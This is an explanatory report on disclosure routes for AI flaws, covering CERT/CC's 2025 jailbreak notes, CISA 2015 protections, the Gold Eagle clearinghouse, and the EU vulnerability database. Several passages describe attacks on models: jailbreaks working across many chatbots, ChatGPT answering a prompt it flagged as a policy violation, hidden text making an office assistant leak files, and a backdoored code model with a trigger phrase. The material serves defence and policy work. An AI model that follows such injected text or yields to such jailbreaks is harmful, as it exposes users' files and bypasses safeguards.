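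AI flaws go through the same system. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* dates the decision to that summer. In its November announcement of the team, the institute directed people who find AI flaws to CERT/CC's existing form. VINCE can now also receive reports from FLARE-AI.

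### CERT/CC's notes on jailbreaks

In 2025 CERT/CC published two notes that show how this process works for purely behavioral flaws. The earlier one, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), concerned a single supplier. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on December 16, 2024, and published the note 45 days later, on January 30. Its staff had reproduced the jailbreak several times. ChatGPT removed their prompt as a violation of its usage policies but then answered it. If the report had left out that detail, a supplier might have seen the removal and concluded that the safeguard had worked. According to the note, OpenAI mitigated the problem.

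CERT/CC published the second, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), on April 25, 2025, and last revised it four days later. Two researchers had each reported a jailbreak that worked on many companies' services with almost no change in wording. One affected eight services and the other seven. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but considered the risk higher because they worked on so many services.

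| Supplier | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Reply recorded in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Statement of March 27 |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X (for Grok) | April 8 | 17 | None |

Handling many suppliers in one case can leave some with less time than others. The dates show that X had about a third as much time as the first five suppliers. The note also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks but has no entry for Microsoft, so it doesn't show whether or when CERT/CC contacted the company.

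The second note's text says that various suppliers provided statements and changed their services, but its supplier list contains a statement only from DeepSeek. This doesn't mean the other six ignored CERT/CC. The earlier note has the same inconsistency, since its text quotes an OpenAI spokesperson but its supplier list records no statement from OpenAI. Companies apparently reply outside the form, and nobody adds their replies to the list. Still, a reader of the second note can't tell which services changed or how.

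DeepSeek thanked CERT/CC and agreed that its model had been jailbroken, but argued that this was a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. It said the model had made up what looked like leaked internal information. The supplier list therefore gives DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected", while the text of the same note names DeepSeek among the affected services. Each entry makes sense under its own definition of a vulnerability, but an IT department that reads only the status field would be misled.

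CERT/CC has favored the broader definition for some time. The 2021 Carnegie Mellon University slide deck *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* treats a vulnerability as something that allows the violation of a security policy, and discusses what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers. Under that definition, a jailbreak can count as a vulnerability even though nobody can identify faulty code. But neither of the 2025 notes lists a CVE identifier, so a company that tracks flaws only by CVE number would have missed both.

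The format of the notes also makes them hard to act on. The machine-readable copy of the second includes a warning that such notes primarily identify suppliers, not specific products. For ordinary software, a customer can find the affected versions in the supplier's own advisory and install the update, but the jailbreak notes give no version to install. A company that has built a customer-service bot on one of the listed models learns that its supplier had a problem, but would have to test the bot itself to find out whether the problem remains.

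### Do software procedures suit AI flaws?

According to Carnegie Mellon University, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI incident team, thinks the AI community should learn the existing security procedures and change them where necessary. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between established disclosure and AI security, argues instead that methods borrowed from cybersecurity are "doomed to fail" with AI flaws. The difficulties it lists include protecting the intellectual property in data and models, getting the right organization to take ownership of a flaw, and deciding what information would let others learn from a report.

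The 2025 notes give each side some support. CERT/CC reported two jailbreaks to seven suppliers, kept to a schedule and published a warning, using procedures it had developed for software. That is hard to reconcile with "doomed to fail". But the paper was right about ownership. The only supplier with a recorded statement disputed that the finding was the kind of vulnerability that needs a fix, and the process gave CERT/CC no way to settle the dispute.

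A finder who reports directly to developers has the same problem with less support. Gleave's nonprofit, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers before release and has personal contacts at others. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers dispute how severe FAR.AI's findings are, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. CERT/CC can't force a developer to act either, but it can set a publication date that the developer doesn't control and tell the other affected companies before then.

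## Legal protection for sharing with the US government

A company that reports a flaw to the government creates a document that an injured customer, a journalist or a regulator might want to use against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015, limits such uses. The Act doesn't specifically address AI, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), so how much it protects someone who reports an AI flaw depends on how broadly its general definitions apply. It also expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it.

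### What a firm gets for sharing

The Act lets people and organizations outside the federal government share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the government or each other. According to the text on GovInfo, the federal publishing site, they may do so "notwithstanding any other provision of law". An indicator is, roughly, technical information about an attack or a weakness. A defensive measure is a way to detect or stop an attack, such as a filter for hidden instructions. Sharing is voluntary, and the Act gives no agency the power to demand a report.

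Suppose the supplier of the office assistant from the earlier examples tells CISA that hidden text can make the assistant leak files. The Act then has these effects:

- Nobody can successfully sue the supplier for making the report. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss such a case. A customer could still sue over the leak itself.
- Agencies must withhold the report from anyone who files a public-records request, whether under federal, state or local law.
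- The supplier keeps any legal privilege and trade-secret protection that the information already had. Privilege is the right to keep certain communications, such as those with a lawyer, out of court.
- Regulators may not use the report to take action against the supplier's lawful activities. They may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules, and the word "lawful" leaves them some room if the leak itself broke the law.

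The U.S. Code also lets competitors exchange indicators without violating antitrust law, so antitrust law is a weak reason for an AI developer to withhold such findings from its competitors.

Protection from lawsuits depends on how a company shares the information. A company that sends an indicator to the federal government by email, web form or automated feed is protected only if it uses the process run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. The two exceptions are follow-up conversations about an indicator the government already has, and a regulated firm's communications with its own regulator. A supplier that emails only the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the Commerce Department, may therefore lack the protection it would have had if it had written to CISA. A report to CERT/CC doesn't have to go through DHS, because CERT/CC belongs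 to a university, but the federal public-records exemption covers only what the government receives.

DHS also runs Automated Indicator Sharing, an exchange whose participants sign an agreement and connect their own server. It suits machine-readable facts such as a malicious web address, but a behavioral flaw would usually need a written report that includes the test conditions and success rate. The Congressional Research Service says that participants can share manually and still receive protection because they have signed the agreement. The statute is broader and requires DHS to open its process to any non-federal sender.

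Senders must also remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The office assistant's supplier should describe the kind of files that leaked without including the files.

### Which AI findings are cyber threat indicators?

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following, or a combination of them:

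- malicious reconnaissance, such as unusual traffic that seems to be probing a system for weaknesses;
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a security vulnerability;
- a security vulnerability, including unusual activity that suggests one exists;
- a method of getting a legitimate user to enable such an attack unwittingly;
- malicious command and control, meaning a method of unauthorized remote access to a system or use of it;
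- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of stolen data;
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law forbids disclosing it.

Two further definitions matter for AI. A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A security control protects against unauthorized efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its information.

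The flaw in the model server clearly qualifies because it is an attribute of software that lets a stranger run commands only the operator should be able to run.

The office assistant's flaw is almost as clear. The user has legitimate access to the files and unwittingly enables the theft by asking the assistant to read a document. The attacker's unauthorized effort to obtain confidential information is a cybersecurity threat, and the hidden text is an attribute of that threat. This would be true even if, as a skeptic could argue, no security control failed because the supplier had given the assistant permission to open and send files.

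The poisoned model probably qualifies too. A programmer who uses its insecure code opens a product to attack without knowing it, and other defenders need the trigger phrase and the file's hash to recognize the model. The finding might qualify even if careless training had caused the behavior, since a vulnerability can be accidental. The argument is weaker if the finder has shown only that the code looks bad, not that it would let anyone past a security control.

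It is unclear whether the jailbreak is an indicator, and the answer may depend on what it unlocks. A chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a chemical weapon protects people rather than a computer system, so it is hard to call it a security control. A refusal to help with a cyberattack fits better because it protects information systems, even though they belong to someone other than the chatbot's operator. The definition requires a control to protect "an information system", without limiting this to the system that contains the control. On this reading, a jailbreak that unlocks working attack code could be an indicator, but one that unlocks a recipe for nerve gas might not be, even though it could be far more dangerous.

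Jailbreaks face another obstacle because the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that solely violate a consumer's terms of service, and a person who jailbreaks a chatbot from a personal account may have done only that. The exclusion doesn't rule out every protection, because the Act also allows people to share information to protect a system from a security vulnerability. But the antitrust exemption applies only to exchanges that help against a cybersecurity threat. Two developers who share information about a chatbot jailbreak with each other therefore have a weaker claim to antitrust protection than a single developer has to protection for reporting it to CISA.

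These readings follow the statute's wording, but a court could disagree. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, reads the definitions similarly. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Daniel said there was a good argument that they already cover much of what AI requires, but still wanted Congress to add terms for problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. These attacks may use only ordinary accounts and questions, so they raise some of the same doubts as jailbreaks.

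### The Act's lapses and its status in December 2026

The Act's ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and its protections lapsed for about six weeks. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the funding law that reopened the federal government revived the Act on November 12 and extended it through January 30, 2026. Congress missed that deadline too, and President Trump signed a second extension on February 3, which kept the Act in force through September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding law then moved the expiry date to December 11, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

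None of this changed the protections. According to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date. That helps firms that shared information during the first gap, but a firm deciding whether to share during a gap can't know whether Congress will later protect it retroactively. Information shared before an expiry stays protected afterwards, so a firm with a finding ready has a reason to send it before December 11.

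In early December 2026 the Act was still in force. Another short extension seemed most likely, since Congress had not finished its annual spending bills. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that the White House had suggested funding the government through March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. Earlier stopgap funding bills had extended the Act, but a new one would do so only if Congress included the extension again.

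A long renewal has broad support. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, described a letter in which 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension into the annual defense bill. The House version of the bill includes the extension, but the Senate version doesn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, opposes a long renewal unless it includes an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Trump administration cyber officials want an extension without such additions.

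The Congressional Research Service warned that private exchanges of threat information, and even the market for cybersecurity services, might collapse if the Act lapsed. But Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change in sharing, though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. His own members had already committed to sharing, so they may not be typical. An AI company that has never shared a finding with the government is more like those new organizations, and its lawyers would have to approve a new practice under a law that may expire within days.

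### CIPAC and its replacement

The Act mainly protects exchanges of technical information. For wider discussions, companies and officials relied on the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* describes it as the main framework for such cooperation for nearly two decades. Under CIPAC, industry and government councils for each sector met to exchange information and agree on recommendations. They were exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires advisory bodies to meet in public.

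Companies also believed that CIPAC protected them legally when they spoke openly with competitors. An official told CyberScoop that executives up to CEO level counted on this "liability shield". Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association told Congress that the protections were critical to open dialogue.

DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025. About 15 months later, it announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), in a notice scheduled for publication on July 1, 2026. CISA manages ANCHOR-CI and appoints its members. CyberScoop lists four types of council, which cover federally designated infrastructure sectors, threats that cross sectors, particular industries, and regions. An AI flaw that affects both banks and hospitals would fit best in a cross-sector council, since those deal with emerging threats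 such as zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws attackers can use before a fix exists).

ANCHOR-CI restores a formal place for industry and government to talk, but not the liability protection that CIPAC provided. DHS has exempted key meetings from public transparency laws because of their sensitive subjects. *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, from the health sector's information-sharing center, Health-ISAC, says industry valued liability protection more than any other feature of CIPAC because it let executives discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure. In *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration*, from the water utilities' center, WaterISAC, Jennifer Lyn Walker, WaterISAC's director of infrastructure cyber defense, hoped for renewed collaboration but found the missing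 protections and limited terms concerning. ANCHOR-CI will initially run for two years, and the DHS secretary can extend it, according to The HIPAA Journal's *ANCHOR-CI Framework Strengthens Partnerships and Information Sharing to Secure Critical Infrastructure*.

The 2015 Act fills part of this gap while it remains in force. If several banks meet after an attack on their AI assistants, they can exchange the planted text and help each other block it without violating antitrust law. The Act less clearly covers a general conversation about which suppliers' assistants are too risky to keep using, because competitors who jointly drop a supplier can face antitrust claims. If the Act expires, the banks would lose its protection even for exchanging and blocking the planted text, and ANCHOR-CI offers no substitute.

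### What an individual researcher gets

An individual who shares an indicator has the same protection from lawsuits as a company, because the U.S. Code includes any person in its definition of a "private entity". The Act doesn't protect the testing that produced the finding. It does protect firms for some monitoring of their own computer systems or, with written consent, someone else's. A researcher who breaks into a company's server without permission and then reports the flaw to CISA is protected only for the report.

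Legal risk therefore depends more on how a researcher tests than on how they report. A researcher who installs and attacks the model server on their own computer, or downloads the poisoned model and runs it at home, hasn't entered anyone else's system. Testing the office assistant is riskier because it runs on the supplier's machines, although using one's own account and a harmless test file reduces the risk. Jailbreaking a hosted chatbot may violate the supplier's terms, and the Act doesn't stop the supplier from closing the researcher's account.

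A report to the government can also become evidence against the person who sent it. The Justice Department receives indicators from DHS, and the government can legally use them to prosecute certain crimes, including offenses under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2022 the department adopted a policy against charging good-faith security research under that law, but it can change the policy, which doesn't stop companies from suing. The best protection for testing is usually the supplier's own written promise not to pursue researchers who follow its rules.

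The Act overrides other laws that would forbid sharing, but its text on GovInfo leaves private contracts, such as nondisclosure agreements, in place. A researcher who joins a bounty program and signs an agreement not to discuss a jailbreak probably can't rely on the Act to tell CISA about it. Researchers who want to be able to tell CISA can ask for an exception in the agreement before signing.

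## Gold Eagle and software flaws found by AI

CERT/CC's procedures suit a person reporting a single flaw. In 2026 AI models began producing flaw reports in bulk, and software maintainers couldn't keep up. The US government responded with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to check these reports, remove duplicates and get the most dangerous flaws fixed first.

### Why maintainers fell behind

A model can read a program much faster than a person, but someone still has to reproduce each flaw, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and release it. In the PHP case, the process stalled at the repair.

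The gap between bugs reported and bugs patched can be large. *Gold Eagle*, by Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris, says that only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid bugs reported by Anthropic, or about 6%, had a patch. That figure is uncertain because, according to Moussouris, Anthropic's public dashboard had been stuck at 27 fixes since May 22, and Anthropic was apparently not keeping it current. Most of the bugs were still unpatched by either count.

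Duplicate reports add to maintainers' work. If hundreds of people run the same few models on the same popular libraries, many will find the same bugs, and an unpaid maintainer has to read each report to find out whether it contains anything new.

Attackers have the same tools and, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. In March the security firm Mandiant said patches came an average of seven days after the first attacks.

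Even one flaw can take months to fix if many products contain it. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* gives the example of the 2021 flaw in Log4j, an open-source component that records what a program does. CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected products because few suppliers document the open-source code they use.

### What section 2(d) of the order requires

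President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse that "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities", discovers and validates them, and coordinates and prioritizes repairs and patch distribution (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The secretary had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA.

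Suppose two banks, a power company and a federal agency all plan to run a model over the same open-source compression library. Deconflicting the scans means telling them about each other's plans, so that one scans the library and the others use their computing time elsewhere. The scan produces 40 suspected flaws. Validation means trying to reproduce them, and perhaps 15 turn out to be real. If two of the 15 let an attacker take over a machine, and hospital equipment uses the library, the clearinghouse should put those two first. Once the maintainers have a patch, it has to reach the hospitals, many of which have never heard of the library.

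The order also tells the clearinghouse to discover flaws itself. A senior White House official told reporters that it would use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos for this. (Another part of the order, on giving the government access to models before their release, is a separate program.)

Section 2(d) makes industry's participation voluntary and provides no budget. The White House (2026) said the partners had built the system with the government's existing authorities and resources. Gold Eagle therefore has no new power to require reports or repairs, and apparently no new money.

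### Who runs it

The White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14, 12 days after the order's deadline, and said the clearinghouse was already taking in vulnerabilities. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, Treasury hosts it, and the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA contribute to it. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't named the agency in charge of daily operations. CISA said in its August 14 fact sheet that it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

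The division of labor matters to a company's lawyers because the 2015 information-sharing act may give less protection to a finding emailed directly to Treasury than to one sent through CISA. The whole program depends on that act, and in July a senior official told reporters that without its renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged."

It is also unclear who takes part. Two weeks after the launch, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) listed participation among the details missing from the announcement, including which AI developers would make models available. SC Media expected Anthropic to join, although the company's relations with the administration had been rough. In June the government had forced Anthropic to take Mythos and Claude Fable 5 offline over security worries, and it did not relax the order until weeks later.

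### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

Public accounts differ on whether reports go first to Gold Eagle or to CERT/CC's VINCE platform. The law firm Steptoe says anyone can file a report through VINCE, which then refers it to Gold Eagle for sorting. According to CISA's August description, as summarized in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), Gold Eagle sorts reports first, and a case is then opened in VINCE for those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure.

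Both may be true. VINCE has a public form for individual reports, and Gold Eagle may take in large batches from participating companies and pass the good ones along. CISA's guidance, quoted in the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), supports this reading: "for traditional vulnerability disclosure, continue to use VINCE." A researcher with one finding should therefore file it in VINCE as before, even if a model helped to find it. A company with 500 machine-generated reports should ask CISA how to submit them. (Readers who look up the July coverage will find VINCE under the name "VINTS", which seems to be a mishearing from the press call.)

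Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE will use automation and AI to analyze and rank reports before CERT/CC gets them for possible disclosure. CISA lists removing duplicates among Gold Eagle's functions, but the method doesn't seem to be public. Removing duplicates is hard because two models can describe the same missing check in completely different words. Two nearly identical reports can also concern separate bugs in the same function, and if the software merges them, the maintainer may fix one bug and close both reports.

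The results are supposed to go to software suppliers, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure. In July officials were still building a way to distribute them without leaks. Leaks will be hard to prevent if operators are told about a flaw before a patch exists, since the PHP flaws leaked from a much smaller group. Organizations that can't run such scans themselves probably have the most to gain. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, made this point about local governments and small utilities in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*.

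Gold Eagle isn't the place to report a break-in. Wiley's lawyers advise companies to keep using the existing incident channels for an active attack.

### Does it accept flaws in AI systems?

Public descriptions of Gold Eagle don't seem to specify what kinds of product it covers. The executive order applies to "software vulnerabilities" but doesn't define the term. CISA's phrase "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting" refers to how someone found a flaw, not to the kind of product that has it.

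An ordinary coding error in an AI product should qualify for Gold Eagle. If an AI system found the bug in the model server from the earlier examples, Gold Eagle was built for that kind of report. The office assistant that leaks files is a less certain case. Its supplier could fix the leak by changing the assistant's permissions, which looks like a software repair, but the underlying weakness is in the model's behavior.

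Jailbreaks fit Gold Eagle worst, because the steps it automates depend on features that a jailbreak lacks. A coding error's location helps show that two reports concern the same bug, but often nobody can tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks exploit the same weakness in a model. There is also no patch to distribute to the model's users. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would still be useful, since models can generate them in bulk, just as they generate bug reports. CERT/CC has published notes on jailbreaks, so a finder can report one in VINCE, but should write the report for CERT/CC's analysts and not count on Gold Eagle to handle it.

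### The critics and the replies

Some of the best-informed criticism comes from people with a commercial interest in the subject. Moussouris advises organizations on handling vulnerability reports and coauthored the international standards for it. Dan Lorenc, who is more favorable, runs Chainguard, which has a coordination project of its own. (Chainguard is also the distributor that, according to the PHP Foundation, released the PHP fix early.)

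Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but has no authority to order them, according to SC Media. This is a real weakness when a large commercial supplier ignores a serious flaw, but an order wouldn't achieve much with a volunteer who maintains a software library in their spare time. A volunteer needs to know which of 200 reports matters, and preferably to receive a tested patch with it. Officials said in July that engineers from government and industry would work on the fixes together. Lorenc told Cybersecurity Dive that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it is an important role for government. The government also knows more than most suppliers about what foreign hackers are after.

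Outside researchers will also keep scanning whatever they like. Moussouris said deconfliction "only works on the people inside the tent", and nobody has really rebutted this. She suggested the smaller goal of stopping government agencies from scanning the same software twice. Lorenc agreed that people won't think of Gold Eagle first when they find a flaw, but thought they might turn to it for one that needs national coordination. Both predict a much more modest role for it than the "unprecedented" coordination the White House announced.

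The risk of theft is harder to dismiss. A database of serious, unrepaired flaws would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments, and Moussouris called it a "bug jackpot". VINCE already held such reports before Gold Eagle, so the risk isn't new, but it grows with the number of reports. The agencies have also had security failures. Hackers have broken into Treasury before, and CISA left keys to its Amazon cloud account in a public code repository for six months, according to Moussouris. The administration said in July that it was designing the distribution system to prevent leaks, but SC Media noted that it hadn't explained how it would protect sensitive data.

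Moussouris's broadest objection is that finding bugs "was never the bottleneck", because organizations lack the people and procedures to handle the bugs they already know about. A clearinghouse that finds more flaws could therefore make matters worse, but section 2(d) covers repairs and patches as well as discovery. Moussouris accepts that removing false and duplicate reports before they reach maintainers would be valuable, if the government does it well. Lorenc considers the worry about false reports a bit outdated, because companies have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. If Lorenc is right, Moussouris's case is stronger, because when most reports are valid, filtering saves less time and the shortage of people to write and install patches matters more.

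CERT/CC may also be short of people. Moussouris said it doesn't have the money for enough analysts to run a program of this size, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait weeks or months for review. Some might then wait longer than the 45 days CERT/CC normally allows before publishing a flaw.

A central body also cannot set priorities for everyone. A flaw in a program that displays medical scans is urgent for a hospital and irrelevant to a bank. CISA's directive on which updates federal agencies should install first has four criteria, and Moussouris argues that at least two depend on the organization. Gold Eagle can still report that attackers are using a flaw, which every recipient would want to know.

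Some critics would rather not have Gold Eagle at all. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, said that the private sector was doing a great job and that the government should restaff CISA, which Congress had already put in charge of this work. Several experts doubted that Treasury had the expertise. The argument for Treasury is that it encountered the problem early, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. This helps explain the choice but is a weak justification for it, since most of the affected software has nothing to do with banking and maintainers have worked with CERT/CC for decades.

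### Akrites, Athena and other private efforts

Three private projects that each overlap with Gold Eagle appeared within about a month of its launch. According to Moussouris, the Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena orchestrates findings, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells fixes.

The overlap creates a new version of the problem Gold Eagle was supposed to solve. If one company reports a flaw to Akrites and another reports the same flaw to Gold Eagle, neither body can tell that the reports match unless they share unpublished findings. Lorenc hopes the projects will cooperate and expects that "there's going to be some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Until one exists, a finder should start with the software's maintainers and ask which of these bodies they already work with before sending the details anywhere else.

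### Results so far

Moussouris urged the government to measure repair rates and times before the program started, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". As of early December 2026, neither Treasury nor CISA seems to have published such a baseline, or even a count of the reports received, duplicates removed or flaws fixed. CISA was still promoting the program in October, when Chris Butera, one of its cyber leaders, spoke in Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2026* (2026) about how it was coordinating bug discovery. The White House's statement in July that intake had begun remains the main public evidence of activity. Some secrecy about unrepaired flaws is necessary, but publishing a monthly total wouldn't help an attacker.

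### The cryptography findings

In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement of December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and pose no immediate threat to the public. No clearinghouse could have handled these flaws by distributing a patch. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The statement doesn't mention Gold Eagle, and it is unclear whether the clearinghouse was involved.

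Coordinated disclosure depends on a supplier who can fix the product before the flaw becomes public. Here the fix is to replace the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Every organization that uses the old methods has to make the switch, and if all of them were told under embargo, the information would soon leak.

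On December 2, the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new methods. In a separate statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, it said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). It didn't specify which systems (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to switch.

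Anthropic and OpenAI said they had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and that they were adding safeguards to keep the models from helping to develop new attacks. They defended the testing, saying that early discovery gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

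Withholding the details made the danger harder to judge. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic week in which even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. A bank's security chief could learn from the December 2 statements that some widely used cryptography was flawed, but not whether the bank used it or how long the bank had to respond. The companies' own plans were perhaps the best clue. They brought their switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier, which suggests that they consider the danger serious but not a matter of days.

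Holding back the method made sense because publishing it would have helped attackers immediately, while defenders need months or years to switch. But it probably won't stay secret that long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and they acknowledge in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs." An adversary may find such weaknesses too, and would have no reason to announce it.

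Anthropic has published other cryptographic findings. Earlier in 2026 it described improved attacks, found with Claude Mythos Preview, on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On November 30 it also disclosed a theoretical attack on the newer, quantum-resistant standards, and outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Anthropic seems to publish an attack unless somebody might use it against a real system, in which case it goes to the government first.

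The companies have given no date for publishing the cryptographic weaknesses, whereas an ordinary embargo has an agreed end date, even if the parties later move it. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check their statement that they reported the findings promptly.

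## How flaws enter the European Vulnerability Database

The European Vulnerability Database (EUVD) lists flaws that are already public, whereas VINCE and Gold Eagle handle flaws that are still secret. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the database, and anyone can search it for free. Much of its content comes from CVE records, so a coding error in an AI product will usually get an entry, but a jailbreak usually won't.

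### What the law requires

The EUVD exists because of the NIS2 Directive, a 2022 EU law on cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Article 12 requires each member state to name one of its CSIRTs as a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. A finder can contact that team, anonymously if they wish, when a supplier doesn't respond.

The same article requires ENISA to maintain a database of publicly known vulnerabilities in information technology products and services. An entry must describe the flaw, the affected products, the severity and any available patch. If there is no patch, the entry should include the authorities' advice on reducing the risk. Organizations may register flaws in the database, but Article 12 doesn't require them to.

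The European Commission announced the launch of the European Vulnerability Database (EUVD) on May 13, 2025 (*EU launches a European vulnerability database to boost its digital security*, 2025). It expected the EUVD to help organizations meet their NIS2 duties on supply chains and vulnerability management. For example, a hospital can check whether software it plans to buy has known flaws.

### From a CVE record to an EUVD entry

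Suppose the maintainers of the flawed model server from the earlier examples have released a patch, and a numbering authority has published a CVE record. The EUVD imports the record and gives the flaw a second number. For example, Computer Weekly reports that a Windows flaw disclosed in May 2025 is CVE-2025-32709 on the CVE list and EUVD-2025-14439 in the EUVD. The EUVD entry shows both numbers.

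ENISA then adds information from other sources, including GitHub's advisory database and Japan's JVN iPedia, according to its FAQ, reproduced in beSpacific's *European Union Vulnerability Database*. The EUVD also links to warnings from national CSIRTs and to suppliers' patching instructions. A program called Vulnerability-Lookup matches records of the same flaw, according to CyberMaterial's *New EU Vulnerability Database Launched*.

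SC Media's *European vulnerability database debuts amid CVE shakeup* lists the main fields of a finished entry: a summary, the affected products, the dates of publication and last update, the organization that assigned the number, and any outside advisories and remedies. The EUVD uses a standard machine-readable format, so a company's software can compare new entries with its list of installed products.

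An entry can also show how urgent the flaw is. The CVSS score rates severity from 0 to 10. The EPSS score estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. If CISA lists the flaw in its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, the EUVD marks it as exploited. The site has separate views for critical flaws, exploited flaws and flaws whose handling European bodies coordinated, so an IT department with little time can start with the exploited ones.

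The scores are useful but not enough to set priorities on their own. *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (Ruohonen, 2026) examined 1,510 entries marked as exploited. Their median severity was above 8 and their median EPSS score was 73%, but the mean EPSS score was only 56%, so the lower-scoring half averaged below 40% even though attackers had already used these flaws. Some of the flaws were old, and attackers may have lost interest in them, but a low EPSS score is still a weak reason to postpone a patch.

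### Flaws that reach the EUVD through a European CSIRT

Some flaws enter the database through a European CSIRT. If the model server's maintainers ignored a Polish researcher, the researcher could report the flaw to Poland's CSIRT, which would coordinate disclosure and arrange a CVE number. After disclosure, the flaw would appear in the EUVD's view of European-coordinated flaws. If it could seriously affect organizations in several member states, ENISA would help their CSIRTs work together.

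Flaws reported to ENISA's separate, non-public Single Reporting Platform can also enter the EUVD, but only after a fix exists and the manufacturer agrees, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Announced Its CVE Root Now Covers 20 Numbering Authorities* (2026).

How well the CSIRT route works depends heavily on the country. Ruohonen found 1,291 entries that ENISA or a European CSIRT had coordinated, nearly all from late 2024 onward. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, had assigned more than all the other public authorities combined. Poland came second, and Finland and Slovakia had handled a few. ENISA's own share was about 2%. Spain's lead may partly reflect experience, since INCIBE supervised other numbering authorities before ENISA did. The figures are from early 2026, when the number of coordinated entries was growing quickly, so other countries may have become more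 active since.

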